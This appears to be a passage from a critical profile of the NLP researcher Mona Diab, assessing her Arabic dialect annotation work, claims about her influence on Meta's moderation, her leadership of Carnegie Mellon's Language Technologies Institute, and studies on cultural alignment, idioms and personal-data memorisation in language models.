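Bergman and Diab tested the problem on Facebook. They took texts that annotators living in Morocco had labelled for hate speech, about 3,000 from each of ten Arab countries. Experts from each country then relabelled the texts from their own country. The Morocco-based annotators agreed with the experts most often on Moroccan texts, at 87 per cent. They were more lenient towards Moroccan texts than towards those of any other country except Saudi Arabia. They may have recognised the jokes and idioms that made a text harmless, or they may have given their own community the benefit of the doubt.

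Another possible explanation is that Moroccan texts were easier for everyone to judge. The experts agreed with one another 92 per cent of the time on Moroccan texts but only 64 per cent of the time on Egyptian ones. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed annotators from several countries to label texts from one another's countries.

The paper makes eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | Reason |
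|---|---|
| Collect texts that represent the intended users, and refresh them | Systems can harm groups that are missing from the data, and events change what people write about |
| Try out the instructions and labelling screens with annotators | Annotators have to understand the task, which may require a translation into their dialect |
| Choose annotators who represent the people whose texts they label | They need to know the local context as well as the language |
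| Test their knowledge of the dialect and culture | Many Arabs know Egyptian from the media but miss its nuances, and most standard tests cover only MSA |
| Send each text to annotators who know its dialect | Speakers of one variety often can't understand another |
| Let annotators skip or redirect texts | Programs that sort texts by dialect make mistakes |
| Check the labels for errors and bias | A model trained on bad labels will repeat them |
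| Offer annotators rest and psychological support | The texts can be disturbing, and rates of post-traumatic stress are high in the Arab world |

These measures cost money, and there is no obvious point to stop dividing Arabic into smaller groups. Bergman and Diab advised teams to cover fewer dialects if they couldn't afford good annotation for all of them. That advice is sensible for a research dataset but harder for Facebook to follow, because it has to moderate posts in every dialect.

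Other researchers on Arabic have cited the paper in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) and *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025).

### The claim about Arabic at Meta

Carnegie Mellon University made a much larger claim when it announced Diab's appointment in August 2023. It said her work led Meta to give up the idea that Arabic was "monolithic", which improved translation and hate speech detection. Diab gave Mills and Murray much the same account in 2024: "I challenged Meta to account for these variations". The university probably got its version from her, so the two accounts are hardly separate evidence. Neither includes a date, a specific product or a measurement.

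The best outside evidence concerns content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules. In May 2021, after Diab had joined Meta, fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas, and civil society groups complained that Facebook and Instagram were restricting Palestinian speech. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in September 2022 (BSR, 2022).

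BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. It suggested two causes connected with dialect. Meta may not have sent posts to reviewers who understood the dialect, and its Arabic classifiers, the programs that flag posts likely to break the rules, were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic. One reason was that the classifiers had learned from reviewers' decisions, including wrong ones. Bergman and Diab had warned about the same problem four months earlier.

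The Intercept (2022) reported that the Arabic system "doesn't work well", but BSR called the lower accuracy only "likely". BSR also urged Meta to "continue" work on sending posts to reviewers by dialect, so some of that work had evidently begun while Diab was there.

Meta's later reports show that the work went slowly. Meta (2022) replied to BSR that it had researched ways to match posts with reviewers and had started experimenting with a program to identify dialects. In a report on its work up to June 2023, Meta (2023) announced that it would add dialect identification to its systems. The company had also concluded from two years of data that matching posts with reviewers by dialect would make its moderation of the most serious content more precise. The matching was still in development and required "a fundamental change in our systems". Diab moved to Carnegie Mellon two months after the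 period the report covers.

Meta (2024) reported that it had directed Arabic posts "more appropriately" after the attacks of October 7, 2023, but the full system was still unfinished in June 2024. In October 2024, civil society organisations complained in a letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), that Meta had done too little about BSR's findings. Meta launched the system in November, according to Meta (2025). It detects a post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. The company expects this to reduce errors, but it gave no error rates in the 2025 report, its last on BSR's recommendations.

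Meta has therefore stopped treating Arabic as one language in at least part of its moderation. But the main change it has documented came 15 months after Carnegie Mellon described the benefits as already achieved. Diab may well have contributed to that change, because the system closely matches the advice she and Bergman gave on sending texts to the right annotators, and the research Meta mentioned in 2022 could include their study. However, BSR recommended the same thing, and Meta was under public pressure to act. Diab's name does not appear in BSR's review or in Meta's 2022 reply and final report.

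The claim about translation has even less support. BSR's review and Meta's reports on it deal with moderation, and Diab's two translation studies from these years tested Spanish, German, Chinese, Nepali and Sinhala. Neither Diab nor Carnegie Mellon has cited a test showing that Meta also improved its Arabic translation, though it may have.

Only Diab and Carnegie Mellon, her current employer, credit her with changing how Meta handled Arabic. Former colleagues or internal records could confirm her role. To measure the benefit to users, Meta would have to publish its error rates for each dialect before and after November 2024.

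## Leading the Language Technologies Institute: her stated views and the record since 2023

Diab left Meta in August 2023 to direct the Language Technologies Institute (LTI), which had gone three and a half years without a permanent director. Jaime Carbonell founded the institute in 1986 as the Center for Machine Translation, and it took its present name in 1996. After Carbonell died in February 2020, two LTI professors, Jamie Callan and Carolyn Rosé, served as interim directors. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Diab was the LTI's second full-time director.

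When Diab took over, the LTI had 28 core faculty members, 41 staff and 461 students. It offered a doctorate, four master's degrees and an undergraduate concentration. She told Mills and Murray that she had returned to a university because "it's where people begin to study and work with these technologies".

### Diab's views on responsible AI

In the abstract for her May 2023 Edinburgh talk, subtitled "Walking the walk", Diab described researchers racing to win shared tasks, build the largest language model and top leaderboards (public rankings of systems by test score). She asked, "are we losing our soul as a scientific enterprise?"

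Diab had organised shared tasks for years, so she was partly criticising a practice she had helped to spread. A leaderboard shows which system scored highest but not why, and researchers chasing the next small gain have little reason to find out. She hoped that "Responsible NLP" would raise scientific standards in how researchers work and what they choose to build. The abstract included a promise of "more questions than answers" and listed no specific reforms.

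At Carnegie Mellon, Diab put more emphasis on teaching. She wants students to learn what she calls responsible thinking alongside critical thinking and computational thinking (breaking a problem into steps a computer can carry out). Students would consider privacy, security, accountability, inclusion, culture and climate from the start of a project. She told Mills and Murray that she didn't want social responsibility to be a "remedial or reactive attitude".

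Diab's work on Arabic annotation shows why the timing matters, since a company that chooses the wrong annotators has to relabel its data and retrain its programs later. But she has said less about how to teach responsible thinking. Neither the university's notice nor the alumni interview describes a syllabus or a way to tell whether students have learned it.

Diab also wants computer scientists to work with anthropologists, sociologists and ethicists, who can point out assumptions that engineers miss. She thinks the social sciences would benefit too. She wants developers to involve a system's future users, including in judging whether it works. "It's in our interest to learn from them," she told Carnegie Mellon University.

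Diab's main political concern is who sets the values of language models. In the alumni interview, she argued that Silicon Valley mostly does, because its companies can afford to build models at scale. She called this a form of hegemony and linked it to colonialism and imperialism. As an Arab and a Muslim, she worries that people will adopt the technology "blindly". Her example was machine translation, which people have begun to use in courtrooms. It works well for major languages but can fail badly for those with little text online. She wants more AI research in the Arab world and more science in people's native languages.

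Despite these worries, Diab called herself an optimist because "it is human agency that controls it". That reason is in tension with her point about Silicon Valley. If a few companies set the values of these systems, most people have little control over them, so her optimism depends on those companies behaving well or on other people gaining more influence.

Diab does not appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. In the alumni interview, the other guest, the AI philosopher Aliah Yacoub, mentioned "killer robots" but thought that bias and regulation deserved more attention. Diab didn't comment on the remark. Her optimism may mean that she is less worried than some of her colleagues, but she expressed it only briefly, in an interview mainly about culture and education.

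### What the LTI has done since 2023

There is little public record of Diab's work as director. Carnegie Mellon has taught at least one course close to her idea of responsible thinking, *11-830 Ethics, Social Biases, and Positive Impact in Language Technologies* (2024), which introduces students to the ethical implications of language software. But there is no evidence that Diab started it, and the faculty may have planned it before she arrived.

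The university also launched an online certificate in generative AI, with Rosé as its faculty director. The university's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon Announces Online Graduate Certificate to Master Generative AI*, emphasises technical skills. No public source seems to credit Diab with a particular hire, degree or curriculum change.

This is only weak evidence that little has changed, because directors do much of their work through budgets and committees. Comparing the LTI's required courses and faculty appointments in 2023 and 2026 would provide better evidence.

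Diab leads the R3LIT laboratory, which works on trustworthy NLP and on languages with little data, according to her AAST biography. The biography also describes her as active in global AI governance, but it doesn't name the committees she advises. When she was appointed, she was also developing software to read and reconstruct hieroglyphs, work that draws on her Egyptology degree.

Diab's actions match her aims most clearly in her work with Mai AlKhamissi, an anthropologist. AlKhamissi was at Princeton when they published their first study together in 2024. By October 2025 their papers listed her at Carnegie Mellon, but the papers don't give her position or identify who recruited her.

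### Do language models answer like Egyptians or Americans?

That first study, *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024), tried to measure the problem Diab had described, that language models reflect the values of some societies more than others. It tested cultural alignment, or how closely a model's answers match the answers people of a given culture give to the same questions. The other two authors were Badr AlKhamissi of the Swiss university EPFL and Muhammad ElNokrashy of Microsoft Egypt.

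They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. Its latest round covered 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers chose 303 Egyptians and matched each with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status.
2. They chose 30 questions on which cultures might differ, such as whether freedom matters more than security.
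3. They told a model to answer as one of these people, for example a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum with a higher education who considers himself lower middle class.
4. They asked each question in four different wordings, in both English and Arabic. The model answered each wording five times, and they kept its most common answer.
5. They compared that answer with the real person's.

They scored the answers in two ways. The strict score is the percentage of exact matches. The softer score gives partial credit on questions whose answers form a scale:

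score = 1 − |m − r| / (k − 1)

Here m is the position of the model's answer, r is the position of the real person's answer, and k is the number of options. On a four-point scale, an answer one step away from the real one scores 0.67. The researchers left out any question to which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, since it could not show whether a model distinguished the two cultures.

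They tested GPT-3.5 and three smaller models: LLaMA-2-Chat, trained mostly on English; AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English; and mT0-XXL, trained on many languages. The table shows the softer scores as percentages.

| Model | Egypt, asked in English | Egypt, asked in Arabic | US, asked in English | US, asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.08 | 50.15 | 65.95 | 63.77 |
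| AceGPT-Chat | 46.15 | 49.49 | 54.55 | 51.12 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 47.95 | 44.67 | 63.90 | 62.29 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.16 | 46.69 | 53.20 | 57.75 |

All four models matched the Americans better than the Egyptians, by an average of 12 points. Asking in Arabic improved the match with the Egyptians for three of them, but only by 1.5 to 3.3 points. It reduced the match for LLaMA-2-Chat, probably because that model was trained on so little Arabic. AceGPT-Chat's extra training improved its match with the Egyptians by about 5 points when it was asked in Arabic, but reduced its match with the Americans by about 9 points when it was asked in English.

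Some of these differences depend on which questions the researchers counted. When they added back the questions on which the matched people agreed, GPT-3.5's gain from being asked in Arabic fell from 3.1 points to 0.8, and its gap between the two countries fell from 16 points to 11. The American advantage is therefore fairly solid for GPT-3.5, but the benefit of asking in Arabic is less certain.

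The paper also gives no score for random guessing, which makes the Egyptian results hard to interpret. On any question whose answers form a scale, a program that picked a point at random would average at least 50 per cent on the softer score. It would do worse on some other questions, but the Egyptian scores of 45 to 50 per cent may be little better than chance.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the models matched people from higher social classes better than those from lower ones, and men better than women. They reported the same pattern for education, but only seven of the 303 matched pairs were in the lowest education group.

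To improve the match, they tried what they called anthropological prompting, which gave GPT-3.5 seven principles from anthropology before each question. These included the difference between an insider's and an outsider's view of a culture, the influence of income and family, and the idea that no culture is better than another. The model then had to write a paragraph of reasoning before choosing an answer. When it was asked in English, its softer score for Egypt rose from 48.3 to 51.0 per cent, and its exact matches from 24.4 to 28.4 per cent.

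This is a small gain on one model, and the anthropology may not have caused it. The ordinary prompt asked only for an answer, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning step. Separating the two effects would have required a third prompt that asked for reasoning but left out the anthropology.

### What surveys miss

The Arabic questions were in Modern Standard Arabic, not in dialect. The researchers expected Egyptian Arabic to work better if a model had seen enough of it, but did not test this. They also assumed that a language can stand for its dominant culture, which is a difficult assumption for Arabic because so many countries share the language. A model that answers differently in Arabic may be drawing on text from Saudi Arabia or Morocco rather than Egypt.

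Amr Keleg of the University of Edinburgh criticised the idea of a single Arab culture in *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*. One of his examples was ACVA, a set of more than 8,000 true-or-false statements generated by an OpenAI model. ACVA marks as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafés in Arab culture, although they do in many Arab countries. AceGPT, one of the models in the 2024 study, owed its reputation for cultural knowledge partly to this test. Diab and her colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by comparing models with individual Egyptians, but their results can't be extended to Arabs in general.

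Asking a model in Arabic can also make it worse at other cultural tasks. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, had models pick out names, foods and places from matching Arabic and English texts. Llama 3.3 found 99 per cent of the Arab place names in English but only 81 per cent in Arabic. One reason is that many Arab names are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, for example, is both a rice dish and the Arabic for "flipped". Diab studied this problem of words with more than one sense for her doctorate.

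Survey answers are also a poor guide to how a model will talk to someone who wants advice. For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) collected 1,623 open-ended questions on sensitive subjects such as religion, family and gender. Native speakers from five Arab countries rated six models' replies from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) and explained each rating.

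Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, a model built for Arabic, averaged 3.83, but they lost marks for different reasons. In 28 per cent of the explanations for Gemini's low ratings, the raters objected to a secular or Western framing, and in 6 per cent to a factual or scriptural error. For Fanar, they objected to the framing in 6 per cent and to an error in 29 per cent. A multiple-choice survey would miss invented scripture because it doesn't require the model to support its answer.

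A program trained on the human ratings estimated that one sentence telling Gemini to follow Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57. This supports the idea behind anthropological prompting, that instructions can change how well a model fits a culture, but it also shows how easily a model can adopt the expected tone.

Altinisik and colleagues defined appropriateness by norms "widely recognized within Arab societies", so their average scores partly rest on the assumption that Keleg criticised. On the most disputed questions, some raters scored a reply 1 and others scored it 5, each with sensible reasons, so no single correct answer could represent both groups.

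Diab has since criticised survey methods herself. Three of the four authors of the 2024 study joined Yunze Xiao of Carnegie Mellon to examine 20 benchmarks related to culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, described six common faults:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Relying on websites with mostly Western, urban users | Social Chemistry 101 inherits the biases of Reddit's communities |
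| Treating countries as cultures | X-FACTR groups people by nation, which hides ethnic and religious differences |
| Letting a few annotators represent a whole group | SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label |
| Reducing moral judgment to survey answers | MoralBench turns ethics into consensus scores |
| Assuming that people in a culture agree | NormAd treats the majority's answer as correct |
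| Removing the context | BBQ asks about stereotypes without their social history |

At least two of these faults also apply to the 2024 study, which compared two countries through multiple-choice answers. The researchers acknowledged this, writing that prompting methods, including their own, keep the "flawed premise" that surveys or clever prompts can capture a culture.

They recommended that social scientists help lead every stage of a project, from choosing the question to judging the results, and that benchmarks record disagreement instead of removing it. Diab had called for something similar when she was appointed, but in less practical detail. The paper's argument is based on close reading, not an experiment. The researchers did not build a benchmark this way or show that one would predict users' experience better than a survey does.

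### Idioms and personal data

Another of Diab's recent studies does test language in context. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 22 models could understand and use figurative expressions, such as the Egyptian proverb "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers", which means "don't try to outsmart the experts". Its authors include Mai AlKhamissi and Thamar Solorio, who had organised the code-switching contests with Diab.

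They collected 325 Egyptian idioms from a 1949 book. When the models had to choose between two explanations of an expression, they were right 76 per cent of the time on Egyptian idioms, 87 per cent on Arabic proverbs and 91 per cent on English ones. Guessing would score 50 per cent. For 150 of the idioms, the models also had to choose which of two idioms fitted a sentence, and their accuracy was about 14 points lower than when they chose an explanation.

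Attia and colleagues concluded that models often understand an idiom but fail to use it in the right context. That is plausible, and it fits the later finding by Al Kautsar and colleagues that models understand dialects better than they write them. But the two tests may not have been equally hard. GPT-4.1 wrote the incorrect answer options for the understanding test, and some of them may have been easier to rule out than the ones a native speaker chose for the usage test. An idiom from a 1949 book may also be unfamiliar to many Egyptians today, so a human score would have been a useful comparison.

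Diab has also worked on privacy, one of the concerns she lists under responsible thinking. Language models learn from web pages that contain millions of email addresses and phone numbers, and they can memorise some of them. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote programs to find personal information in the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and checked 1,750 of the results by hand. That left 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet.

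The researchers then prompted Pythia models, which had been trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) from just before each item. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6 per cent of the items exactly. It reproduced almost 20 per cent of the email addresses but few of the phone numbers. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, completed 2.7 per cent of the items.

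Subramani and colleagues recommended that developers remove or disguise personal information before training a model, and released their detection programs for this purpose. They chose Pythia because its training data is public, unlike most developers' data. The percentages may be quite different for current commercial models, which are much larger but may also have had more careful filtering.
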